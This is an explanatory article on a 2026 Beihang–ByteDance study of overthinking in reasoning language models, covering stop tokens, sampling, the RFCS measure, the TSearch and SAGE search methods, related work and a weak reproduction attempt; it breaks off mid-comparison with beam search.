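# Do reasoning models know when to stop thinking? The 2026 ByteDance study and the evidence around it

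## What the study claims, and how a reasoning model stops thinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the chain of thought, or chain for short. Long chains have made language models much better at hard mathematics, but they have also led to what researchers call overthinking, where the model reaches the right answer and then keeps checking and restating it without improving it. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) claims that such models already know, implicitly, when they have thought enough, and that the usual ways of generating text from them hide this.

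One of the paper's examples is a shopping problem. John buys twice as many red ties as blue ones, and red ties cost 50% more. He spends $200 on blue ties, which cost $40 each. How much does he spend altogether? A small model correctly calculates that he buys five blue ties and ten red ones at $60 each, and that $200 plus $600 makes $800. It then writes "Wait" and repeats the whole calculation. It writes that the approach seems right even if there was a slip in the calculation, and calls the total "definitely $800" before giving its answer. After the extra training that the study proposes, the same model gives the first solution in nearly the same words and then stops.

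None of the rechecking changed the answer, but it wasn't necessarily a waste, since a check that finds no error looks useless only afterwards. To show that the model knew it could stop, we would need a sign within the model, present before the recheck, that the recheck would find nothing.

### Who did the work

Fourteen people wrote the paper. Seven work at Beihang University in Beijing and six at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind TikTok; Zixuan Huang, the lead author, lists both affiliations. The project page lists Yikun Ban and Deqing Wang, both at Beihang, as corresponding authors. Huang and colleagues posted the first version online on 9 February 2026 and a revision in May, then presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field.

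The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* calls the paper "a new Bytedance study" and does not mention Beihang. The article doesn't explain the label, but ByteDance is probably the name readers recognise, and half of the authors list it as an affiliation. The label could suggest that the company is reporting on its own products, but none of the models in the study comes from ByteDance.

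### How a model writes, and how it stops

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each round goes like this:

1. The model takes in the question and all the text so far.
2. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (roughly 150,000 of them, for the models in this study) and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. A separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one token by some fixed rule.
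4. That token goes onto the end of the text, and the next round begins.

The study's argument depends on the division between steps 2 and 3. The model produces the probabilities and the sampler chooses from them, so the probabilities could in principle contain information that the sampler's rule doesn't use.

A reasoning model stops thinking through the same token-by-token process that generates its text, without a separate component to check whether the thinking is complete. Its vocabulary includes a stop token that marks the end of the thinking, and the model assigns this token a probability at every step, as it does every other token. When the sampler picks the stop token, the model starts writing its answer. If the sampler never picks it, the thinking continues until the text reaches a length limit, which Huang and colleagues set at 32,768 tokens in their main tests.

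Some older systems had a separate component that decided when to stop. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) built a reasoner out of several language models, one of which they called the halter. After each step of reasoning, the halter received the question and the latest inference, followed by "Do you know the answer?" If it replied yes, it had to produce the answer from that inference; otherwise the system reasoned for another step, and after a preset number of steps it returned "Unknown". They trained the halter on worked proofs, with "No" as the right reply after every intermediate step and "Yes" after the last. On one of their two sets of problems, adapted from school science questions, the halter was right 88.8% of the time when tested on correct proofs. Its accuracy could be measured directly because deciding when to stop was the job of a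 single component, whereas a reasoning model makes that decision as part of choosing the next word.

The stop token has a realistic chance of being chosen only at the end of a reasoning step, which the study's code identifies by a blank line. In the middle of a sum, almost all of the probability goes to tokens that continue the sum. At the end of a step, the main alternatives to the stop token are words that begin a new step, such as "Wait", "So" or "Let". Suppose, using invented figures, that after the first "$800" the model gives "Wait" a probability of 45%, "So" 25%, "Let" 20% and the stop token 10%. Whether the model stops there depends heavily on the sampler.

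Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here it takes "Wait", and the model will stop thinking only when the stop token is the most probable one at the end of a step.

Random sampling draws the next token by chance, according to the probabilities. Here it stops one time in ten. If the chance stays at 10% at each step's end, the number of chances that pass before the model stops follows the same arithmetic as rolling a ten-sided die until a particular face comes up. With a probability *p* of stopping each time, the average number of chances is

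1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*)*p* + 3 × (1 − *p*)²*p* + … = 1/*p*,

which for *p* = 0.1 makes ten. So a model whose first chance comes right after the correct answer will on average write nine more steps before it stops. About half of all runs end by the seventh chance, but 35% are still going after ten and 12% after twenty. With steps of 50 tokens, the average run wastes 450. In a real chain the probability would not sit still at 10%, since each "Wait" makes a fresh round of checking likely and a completed check may make stopping more likely. Still, the arithmetic shows that a long tail of rechecking does not require a model that is blind to having finished. It only requires a stop token that is one plausible continuation among several.

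In their main tests, Huang and colleagues sampled with a common "top-p" setting of 0.95, which affects when the model can stop. The sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until together they hold 95% of the total, and discards the rest. A stop token with a probability of 3% therefore can't be chosen in that round if the tokens ranked above it already hold 95%.

Switching between the two usual rules, greedy decoding and random sampling, barely changes the length of the chains, although the invented example might suggest that greedy decoding makes them much longer. On 100 problems from a standard mathematics test, the smallest model in the study averaged 4,216 tokens with greedy decoding and 4,142 with random sampling, and solved 81% of the problems either way. The largest model averaged 4,505 tokens with greedy decoding and 4,526 with random sampling.

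### Scoring whole chains and whole sets of tries

Both rules concern only the next token. The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Over thousands of tokens this product becomes extremely small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The logarithm of a token's probability, called its log-probability, is zero if the token is certain and more negative the less likely it is. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36. Their log-probabilities are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to −1.02 and average −0.34. Huang and colleagues use this average to measure a model's confidence in a chain. They don't use the sum because every additional token lowers it, so a long chain could score below a short one merely because of its length.

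The study also uses two measures of success throughout. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single response, which is what a user normally gets. Since a single response depends on luck, Huang and colleagues averaged pass@1 over 8 runs on the larger tests and 32 on the smaller ones. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of *k* responses solves, and it can be much higher than pass@1. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that at least one of eight independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

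The study starts from the gap between these measures. Many responses to the same problem often include some that are short and correct, so the model can evidently produce them, but a single response tends to be long and repetitive. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has the potential to reason efficiently and that ordinary sampling obscures it. On this evidence alone the inference is weak, because the responses also include short wrong ones, and someone with an answer key can always pick out the good ones afterwards. The model deserves credit only if the selection relies on something the model itself supplies.

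### The models and the tests

The study uses four models, all with openly available weights, because retraining them required access to the weights. Two are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. These are smaller models trained on R1's output, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The third, DeepScaleR, is the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation after a good deal of further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The fourth, Qwen3-8B, comes from Alibaba and has 8 billion parameters.

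All six main tests are mathematical, and each problem has a final answer that can be compared with a key:

- MATH-500 holds 500 competition-style problems of mixed difficulty.
- AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad.
- AMC23 comes from the easier American Mathematics Competitions.
- OlympiadBench collects olympiad problems.
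- Minerva consists of quantitative problems at university level.

Before any special search or training, the models performed as follows on an easier and a harder test.

| Model | MATH-500: pass@1 | MATH-500: tokens per response | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 83.2% | 4,882 | 20.9% | 11,669 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 86.0% | 3,805 | 25.4% | 9,310 |
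| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |

The best of the four models also writes the most, so overthinking is not just a weakness of poor models. Every model writes between two and three and a half times as much on AIME 2025 as on the easier MATH-500. Some of the extra length is surely working that the harder problems need. Some may come from failed attempts that ran on, and these averages cannot separate the two.

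These models are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, over eighty times as many as the largest model in the study, and even it is nearly two years old. The strongest current models are several generations newer, and school competitions of this kind are no longer difficult for them. Huang and colleagues understandably chose small models, since they retrained all four and had eight graphics processors. But their measurements describe how models of early 2025 stop, and other evidence is needed to extend them to current systems.

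### Two claims, and three senses of "know"

The paper's central claims are that reasoning models "implicitly know the appropriate time to stop thinking" and that current sampling methods obscure this ability. The Decoder puts it more bluntly, saying that the models "actually know when they're done" but common sampling methods don't let them stop.

The claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. A model might have a clear internal signal that it has finished, while its training, rather than the sampler, keeps the stop token's probability low. Or a different sampler might make the reasoning chains much shorter just because it favours short text, without relying on any such signal.

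As worded, the claim about sampling is the weaker of the two. Apart from the top-p cut, random sampling follows the model's own probabilities almost exactly. If the stop token has a 10% chance, the sampler picks it about 10% of the time, so it is odd to say that sampling hides the model's preference. Huang and colleagues themselves, in their review of earlier work, trace overthinking to training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer and does not penalize length, so the model becomes biased towards redundant reasoning over the risk of an error. On that account, the tendency to recheck is already in the probabilities before sampling.

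The project page supports a more defensible reading. Ordinary samplers go by the probability of the next token, whereas Huang and colleagues identify a good short chain by the average probability of all its tokens. On this reading, ordinary sampling doesn't distort anything, but it never compares whole chains by their averages, where the short chain would score higher. TSearch, the search program the study uses to test this idea, follows several chains at once and keeps those with the best averages.

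That leaves the word "know", which can mean at least three things here.

In the *search sense*, a model knows when to stop if short correct chains can be found among those it rates as likely. Similarly, somebody who rambles in every letter she writes may still pick, from ten of her own drafts, a short one that says everything it should. Somebody else can use her judgement to get good letters out of her, but it doesn't show that she can tell, in the middle of a draft, that the letter is done.

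A model knows when to stop in the *signal sense* if something it computes during its thinking shows that its answer is right. It may still keep thinking, just as a person may go back a third time to check the front door even though he would bet money that it is locked. Even a low probability can carry such a signal. If the stop token has a 10% chance after a correct answer and a 0.1% chance everywhere else, it clearly marks the right moment, but random sampling will still run past it nine times out of ten.

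In the *action sense*, the model stops on that signal in ordinary use. This is the person who locks the door and walks away.

The action sense includes the signal sense, since a model that reliably stops at the right moment must be computing something that distinguishes that moment from others. The signal sense does not include the action sense, as the example of the man at the door shows. The search sense does not require the signal sense, because a score for whole chains can sort good from bad even if nothing in the model changes when the answer appears. For instance, short chains might score well because they are fluent and routine, and routine working might tend to be correct on problems the model can solve easily.

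The signal sense also has a looser and a stricter version, which are easy to confuse. The signal may indicate only that the model has settled on an answer, or it may indicate that the answer is right. The two coincide on problems the model gets right, so either would have been grounds to stop at the first $800. But a model with only the looser signal would stop just as promptly on a mistake that another check might have caught.

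Huang and colleagues report that the original models fall short if knowing when to stop means actually stopping at the right time. By their measure, RFCS, the correct answer first appears before the last step of the chain in most of the MATH-500 problems that the models solve. SAGE, a version of the search that proceeds by whole reasoning steps, finds short chains, and SAGE-RL trains the model on some of them so that it stops sooner under ordinary sampling. Huang and colleagues describe this as unleashing an ability that the model already had. But training can also create a new ability, so stopping at the right time after the 600 rounds of training their model went through is not by itself evidence about what the model knew before.

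## Measurements of finished answers: where the correct result first appears

Huang and colleagues take each finished response that ends with the correct answer, split its thinking into steps, and find the first step in which that answer appears. They divide that step's number by the total number of steps and call the result the Ratio of the First Correct Step, or RFCS. If the correct answer first appears in the seventh of twelve steps, the RFCS is 7/12, or about 0.58, and five more steps follow. An RFCS of 1 means that the answer appeared only in the last step.

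Huang and colleagues measured RFCS on MATH-500 for three of their four models: the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B. All three continued past the first correct answer in over half of the samples. A caption on the project page reports that RFCS was below 1 in more than 80% of cases and averaged about 0.6, which means roughly 40% of the steps came after the answer. DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B did not do substantially better on this measure than the weaker distillation. In one response reproduced in the paper, the model reaches the correct answer after 500 tokens and then writes another 452.

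The average RFCS is more informative than the share of chains with an RFCS below 1. A chain that finds the answer in step 11 of 12 and uses the last step to state it has an RFCS of 0.92, so it counts towards the 80%, although hardly anyone would call it overthinking. Steps also differ in length, so 40% of the steps may not be 40% of the tokens.

It can also be hard to say where an answer first appears. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), another study of overthinking, splits the model's finished thinking into chunks at blank lines or at words such as "Wait", then takes the earliest chunk that contains the final answer. This method fails on some multiple-choice questions, where the model argues for an option without writing its letter. Matching text can also place the answer too early. If the answer is 4, a 4 may well turn up in the working long before the model has solved the problem,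 which would make RFCS too low.

### Long answers and wrong answers

Huang and colleagues credit the discovery of overthinking to Xingyu Chen and colleagues, whose paper has the title *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2025). Chen's group observed it especially on easy questions, and the extra text brought no new ways of solving the problem. Huang and colleagues also cite three comparisons of length and correctness:

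- Balachandran and colleagues (2025) found that on AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly five times as much as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was about equally accurate.
- Hassid and colleagues (2025) studied repeated responses by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to problems from AIME and a similar contest called HMMT. The shortest responses beat randomly chosen ones by 2 percentage points and used 31% fewer tokens.
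- Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) looked at the AIME 2025 problems that had drawn both correct and incorrect responses. In 72% of them, the longer response was more likely to be the incorrect one.

We can learn little about when either model should stop from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude, since the two differ in so many other ways. Hassid's and Shrivastava's groups compared responses to the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model solves an easy problem nine times out of ten, using about 2,000 tokens, and a hard one three times out of ten, using about 10,000. If we pool all twenty responses, the short ones are right 90% of the time and the long ones 30%. Length looks harmful even if it makes no difference within either problem, because the hard problem causes both longer responses and more wrong answers.

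Even among attempts at the same problem, longer chains could be wrong more often for a reason other than bad timing. On some attempts a model finds the right approach immediately, and on others it starts with a wrong one, gets results that don't fit and keeps working. The chains from the second kind of attempt will be longer and more often wrong, but cutting them short wouldn't make them right. Huang and colleagues argue that if models reliably stopped at the right moment, longer chains should do better than shorter ones, so they treat the failure of longer chains as a sign of bad timing. This doesn't follow, because a model with perfect timing would also write more when it started with a wrong approach, and would get more of those attempts wrong. The 72% figure also comes from a small sample, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

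Hassid's result is the most useful of the three, because anyone can pick the shortest of several responses without an answer key. But the selection uses only length, not the model's confidence. It also concerns a different kind of waste from RFCS. RFCS describes chains that reached the right answer and then continued. A long wrong chain may never have contained the right answer, in which case a model that could tell when it had finished would have had no reason to stop early.

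### What a check is worth to a model without the answer key

RFCS makes every check after the first correct answer look like waste, because later steps can only confirm that answer or replace it with a wrong one. But Huang and colleagues identify the correct answer using an answer key, which the model doesn't have. RFCS also excludes every response that ended wrong, including any in which one more check would have caught the mistake. To judge whether checking is worthwhile, we need to see what happens after the first candidate answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

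Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight reasoning models, from 7 billion parameters to the full-size DeepSeek-R1. They collected 3,427 responses per model on five mathematics tests. Another language model then marked every line of the thinking that offered an answer, without judging whether the answer was right. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94%. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

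Checking improves accuracy more than you might expect from those percentages. The table compares the first candidate with the final answer for two models from Huang and colleagues' study and for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The last column divides the tokens written after the first candidate by the net gain in accuracy, which gives the number of tokens used per additional right answer.

| Model | Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it | Later tokens per extra right answer |
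|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | MATH-500 | 85.2% | 90.8% | 1,339 | 444 | 7,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,522 | 2,345 | 45,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 2,241 | 2,194 | 69,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | AIME 2025 | 33.8% | 35.4% | 9,085 | 991 | 62,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 12,254 | 3,705 | 128,000 |
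| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 11,823 | 3,558 | 890,000 |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on 39 of the 500 problems and its final answer on only 13, so the thinking after the first answer removed two thirds of the errors. Even so, only a tiny share of reflections are corrective, because Qwen3-8B states an answer about seven times per response on this test, which makes about six reflections. A net gain of 5.2 right answers per hundred responses is therefore less than one per hundred reflections. Most reflections change nothing, mainly because most first answers are already right.

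Some of the gain may come from the way Kang and colleagues count answers. They count a tentative line such as "So the answer is 5?" as a candidate answer, and a model that then replaces it may only have finished its first attempt. But counting doesn't explain all of the gain, since stopping Qwen3-8B after its first answer lowered its MATH-500 score by three points.

Whether the extra correct answers justify the extra tokens depends on the use. Using 45,000 tokens per corrected answer may be too much for a homework helper but could be well worth it for an engineering calculation. The number of tokens per corrected answer also varies widely between models. The 7-billion-parameter distillation gains slightly more than Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with under a fifth of the later tokens. This fits Huang and colleagues' observation that more capable models don't stop more promptly. It also suggests that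 Qwen3-8B could check its answers less, although the distillation makes more first-answer mistakes and so has more to correct.

For every model in the table, a check yields a larger gain on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2025. A likely reason is that mistakes on easy problems are often slips, which a second look can catch, while mistakes on hard problems more often come from a wrong approach that the model will repeat. Kang and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, but that pattern fits these gains. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 is very rough because it depends on a gain of about four responses in 960.

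A check can also do damage. Say the current answer is right with probability *q*, a check repairs a wrong answer with probability *r*, and it spoils a right answer with probability *s*. The check then changes the expected accuracy by

(1 − *q*)*r* − *qs*.

*REIN* (2026) reports both kinds of change in a system that reflects on a draft answer and may decline to answer. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). About 77% of the drafts were already right, so the net gain was just under 2 percentage points. The expression above reaches zero when *q* = *r*/(*r* + *s*), which is about 92% at these rates. If the rates were the same for every answer, a check would help on average when the answer had less than a 92% chance of being right. Above that, it would do net harm even if tokens were free. In practice the rates surely vary, and a cost for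 tokens would lower the threshold.

To stop at the right time, then, a model needs a good estimate of *q* for its current answer, not the answer key. With that estimate, it could check the doubtful answers and leave the rest. Such an estimate would be knowledge in the stricter version of the signal sense. RFCS can't show whether models have it, because RFCS is computed from the answer key and could be the same even if a model had no such estimate.

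### Do models check where checking helps?

Models also check intermediate results before they have any answer to the problem. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided reflective steps into "rethinks", where the model changes its approach, and "rechecks", where it goes back over a result it already has. They used GPT-5 to label the steps written by four reasoning models, two of which also appear in Huang and colleagues' study. Reflective steps often made up around a third or more of all steps. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85–95% of those only confirmed the earlier result.

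Long and colleagues conclude that models overuse checking. But the remaining 5–15% seems to me a reasonable yield for proofreading, particularly early in a chain, where one wrong number can ruin everything after it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) offers some support for this. When a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%, and the corrected steps were more likely than the originals to feed into a correct final answer (20% versus 5%).

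The better evidence of overuse is that Long and colleagues could predict which rechecks would be useless. They recorded past rechecks and their outcomes. When the model began a new recheck, they looked up similar ones, and if those had nearly always confirmed the earlier result, they inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy. Some rechecking can therefore be avoided using information available at the time, without an answer key. But that information came from an external record, and the experiment doesn't show that the model had it too.

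*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reconsideration on request with changes of approach that models make unprompted. Asking for a second attempt, with an added cue to reconsider, raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics, but by less than half a point on crosswords. The benefit was larger when the model was more uncertain, as measured by how spread out its probabilities were. We would expect this if uncertainty at least roughly tracks *q*. Unprompted changes of approach were rare and did not reliably help, even when the model was uncertain. On this evidence, the probabilities contain some information about when a second look would help, but the models don't make good use of it on their own.

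Training may explain part of the mismatch. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) labelled the behaviours in 15,282 chains from 15 models on six tests, then compared how often answers were right with and without each behaviour. Reasoning models corrected themselves and tested hypotheses much more often, and they acknowledged uncertainty three to seven times as often. Yet acknowledging uncertainty was only weakly or negatively associated with being right. Well-calibrated confidence, which matches the actual chance of being right, was among the strongest signs of a correct answer, but training had barely increased it.

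These are associations, and problem difficulty can distort them as it does comparisons of length. On a hard problem, a model has more reason to express doubt and is also more likely to fail. Still, the pattern is what we would see if training had taught models the habit of checking without making them much better at recognizing when a check is needed.

Kang and colleagues found that long, repetitive chains are useful as training material, which may help explain why training reinforces reflection that so rarely changes an answer. They took correct chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, cut after the first through sixth appearances. They then trained two ordinary language models on each version. All six training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest chains covered only about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.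 Even so, the models trained on chains cut at the sixth answer scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on chains cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection for only 0.3.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra passages show the model more than one route to a solution. They also tried to teach correction directly by varying, from none to all, the share of training examples in which the chain fixes a wrong answer. The share made no clear difference, and the candidate answer after a wrong one was correct only about 4–6% of the time. Training on such material taught the models to write more checks and solve more problems at the first attempt, but they did not get better at finding their own mistakes.

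### Attempts to repeat the study

In July 2026 Jude Ighomena of Janna AI Research Labs tried to reproduce the study for the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a community project run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the research site AlphaXiv. Ighomena (2026) generated three responses to each of 50 MATH-500 problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The headline result is that 66.7% of correct responses had an RFCS below 1, which the summary presents as confirmation of the original finding.

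The 66.7% is two responses out of three, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. Yet Claude solved 88% of the problems on the first try, so at least 44 of its responses must have been correct. Nearly all of them were probably left out because the code searches the thinking for an answer inside the "boxed" command, which mathematicians use to frame a final result. Models usually use that command only in the reply that follows the thinking.

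Other figures in the attempt are also questionable. Ighomena reports that the shortest correct response was more accurate than the single-response baseline on 64% of problems. The 64% can't be a comparison of accuracy, because the baseline was right on 88% of problems and could be beaten on at most 12%. Correct responses had shorter thinking on average (347 words, against 473 for incorrect ones), but these averages pool different problems, so the difference may partly reflect difficulty. The correlation was also weak enough that it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

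Ighomena labels the test of the main claim "toy", which Hugging Face's guide to the challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, reserves for work at reduced scale or scope. The guide also allows participants to replace a paper's model with a similar open one. Claude's interface does not provide the probabilities of individual tokens, so Ighomena could not run SAGE. The project could not train with SAGE-RL either. None of this is evidence for or against Huang and colleagues' findings.

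A closer replication should be feasible because the models and test problems are public. The search and training methods are harder to copy exactly without the original code. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues offered in a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page to share their code by email. Another commenter there later linked to an unofficial version.

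## Search experiments: short chains that the model rates as likely

Huang and colleagues built TSearch to find short correct chains without an answer key, using only the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens.

### Scoring a token and scoring a chain

TSearch can rank text by either of two scores. The next-token score, φ, is the log-probability of a single token *yᵢ*, given the question *x* and all the tokens before it:

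φ(*yᵢ*) = log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁),

where π stands for the probabilities that the model computes. Path confidence, Φ, is the average of these scores over the first *k* tokens of a chain:

Φ(*y*₁, …, *yₖ*) = (φ(*y*₁) + φ(*y*₂) + … + φ(*yₖ*)) / *k*.

One unlikely token barely changes the average log-probability of a long chain. Suppose a chain has run for 400 tokens with an average of −0.20, for a total of −80, and the model now gives the stop token a probability of 10% (a log-probability of −2.3). Stopping here brings the total to −82.3 over 401 tokens, an average of −0.205. Random sampling would choose this stop token only one time in ten, but stopping barely lowers the chain's Φ.

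### How TSearch works

The number of chains that the search follows is its exploration width, *m*. Each round goes like this:

1. For each of the *m* unfinished chains, the search lists the 2*m* most probable next tokens. This gives 2*m*² candidates.
2. If the stop token is on a chain's list, the search accepts that chain as finished thinking.
3. It ranks the other candidates by Φ, keeps the best *m* and starts the next round.

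The search ends when it has the requested number of finished chains. If it reaches the length limit first, it adds a stop token to its best unfinished chains. The model then uses greedy decoding to write an answer after each accepted chain.

In step 2, the stop token only has to be on the list, at any rank. A tolerance setting, TR, can make the rule stricter by requiring the stop token to rank within a top fraction of the list. At a width of 4 the list has eight tokens, so a TR of 1 allows any place on it, 0.75 requires a place in the top six, and 0.5 requires a place in the top four. If the stop token is on the list but ranks too low, the search drops that candidate and continues with the others.

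To test whether Φ matters, Huang and colleagues also ranked candidates by φ alone. This version keeps the candidates whose latest token was the most probable and ignores all earlier tokens, so an unlikely token lowers a chain's rank only at the step where it appears.

A small invented case shows the difference. The width is 2. Chain A is the 400-token chain from above, and it has just reached "$800". Chain B is also 400 tokens long, averages −0.21 and is in the middle of a sum, where the next token is nearly certain. These are the candidates that matter:

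| Candidate | Probability of the new token | φ | Φ with the new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then "Wait" | 45% | −0.80 | −0.2015 |
| A, then "So" | 25% | −1.39 | −0.2030 |
| A, then "Let" | 20% | −1.61 | −0.2035 |
| A, then stop | 10% | −2.30 | −0.2052 |
| B, then its likeliest token | 97% | −0.03 | −0.2096 |

With a TR of 1, both versions accept chain A at once, because the stop token is on its list of four. With a TR of 0.5, they reject the stop token because it ranks fourth and the rule requires it to rank first or second. The Φ version then continues chain A with both "Wait" and "So" and abandons chain B. The φ version continues chain A only with "Wait" and keeps chain B, whose next token is nearly certain.

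### Shorter and more accurate

The main test ran the 7-billion-parameter distillation on 100 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, with a limit of about 10,000 tokens. The search had a width of 4 and returned the first chain it accepted.

| Method | TR | Correct | Thinking tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | – | 84% | 3,126 | 3,419 |
| TSearch by φ | 1.00 | 79% | 1,712 | 2,129 |
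| TSearch by φ | 0.75 | 82% | 2,022 | 2,333 |
| TSearch by φ | 0.50 | 89% | 2,176 | 2,609 |
| TSearch by Φ | 1.00 | 92% | 2,213 | 2,609 |
| TSearch by Φ | 0.75 | 92% | 2,221 | 2,621 |
| TSearch by Φ | 0.50 | 91% | 2,212 | 2,632 |

Search by Φ solved eight more problems than random sampling and used 24% fewer tokens. Search by φ, under the loosest rule, gave the shortest responses and the worst accuracy. As the search widened, responses became shorter and more accurate with Φ, while with φ accuracy fell almost as fast as length.

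Huang and colleagues conclude that Φ plays a pivotal role. I'd put it less strongly, because the φ search with a TR of 0.50 reached 89% at the same average length as the best Φ search, and a difference of three problems in a hundred is well within chance. Most of the φ search's shortfall seems to come from accepting low-ranked stop tokens, and a stricter rule removes most of it.

Huang and colleagues also gave the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation and DeepScaleR the full 32,768 tokens on MATH-500 and AMC23. As they widened the Φ search step by step from greedy decoding, accuracy rose and response length fell, until both gradually levelled off. They interpret this as a sign that the models were approaching the limit of a built-in ability to reason efficiently. They summarize the runs by token efficiency, or accuracy divided by response length. This measure is risky because it can favour searches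 that stop too soon. In the table above, the search with the highest token efficiency is the one that scored 79%.

### How much of the gain comes from the design

TSearch returns the first chain to finish, so it would shorten responses even if the model stopped at random. In the earlier example, a model stops with a probability of 10% at the end of each step, so a single chain takes ten steps on average. If we run several chains independently and take the first to stop, the average falls to 5.3 steps with two chains, 2.9 with four and 1.8 with eight. As in the experiment, length drops and then levels off as the search widens. The chains in TSearch share much of their text, which weakens this effect, but a wider search also has a longer list on which the stop token can appear.

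That leaves accuracy to carry the argument. Blind early stopping ought to cost correct answers, and the Φ search gained them. With 100 problems, though, the gain is uncertain. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

so the gap of 0.08 is about 1.75 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Both methods worked on the same problems, so a problem-by-problem count would say more. If the search solved eight problems that random sampling missed and lost none, chance would be a poor explanation (under 1%). If it gained twelve and lost four, the figure would be back at about 8%. Huang and colleagues give only the totals.

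The length limit worries me more than the sample size. In the paper's main tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens, ordinary sampling from the same 7-billion-parameter model solved 91.6% of MATH-500, about the same score as the search reached here. Random sampling probably did worse in this test because some chains hit the 10,000-token limit before reaching an answer. The search guards against this by adding a stop token to an unfinished chain and letting the model answer. Huang and colleagues don't describe a similar safeguard for random sampling.

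Truncation could also explain much of the reduction in length. If eight of the 100 random responses ran to 10,000 tokens, the other 92 averaged 2,847. Shortening the eight to that average would lower the overall average from 3,419 to 2,847 tokens, which is about 70% of the reduction that the search achieved. Preventing runaway chains is useful, but it has little to do with stopping a model from rechecking an answer it has already found.

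Other measurements also make this baseline look weak. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, ran the same model on MATH-500 without search. It solved 91% of the problems with an average of 1,874 tokens, fewer than the search used. The set-ups differ too much for a close comparison, but an ordinary run can evidently be both short and accurate.

The experiment on wider searches is better evidence, because those models had plenty of room for their responses and accuracy still rose. But it covers only the two smallest models, and its baseline is greedy decoding. A more demanding comparison would also draw several random samples and pick one by Φ or by length. Hassid's group already got good results by taking the shortest response.

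Several tries would also be a fairer match for the amount of computation the search uses. The search follows four chains for about 2,200 tokens each, so the model generates or scores almost 9,000 tokens of thinking to produce one response of 2,609 tokens. A commenter on the paper's Hugging Face page raised this objection to SAGE, the step-by-step version of the search. Huang and colleagues replied that they do not claim SAGE is more efficient than ordinary sampling. They wanted to show that with enough width the model is "capable of finding efficient reasoning chains on its own".

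### The comparison with beam search

TSearch is a variant of beam search, a standard method that also follows several texts at once and keeps the most probable. Beam search normally ranks them by total log-probability, whereas TSearch uses the average. The two methods should keep the same chains until the first stop token appears on a list, because all the unfinished chains in a round have the same number of tokens, *k*, and dividing every total by *k* leaves their order unchanged. The average starts to matter only in SAGE, where the steps differ in length.

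What separates the two methods is the treatment of the stop token:

- Beam search treats it like any other token, so a chain that stops survives only if its score is among the best. In the invented case above, beam search would drop the stop, because "Wait" and "So" both score higher. TSearch accepts it straight from the list.
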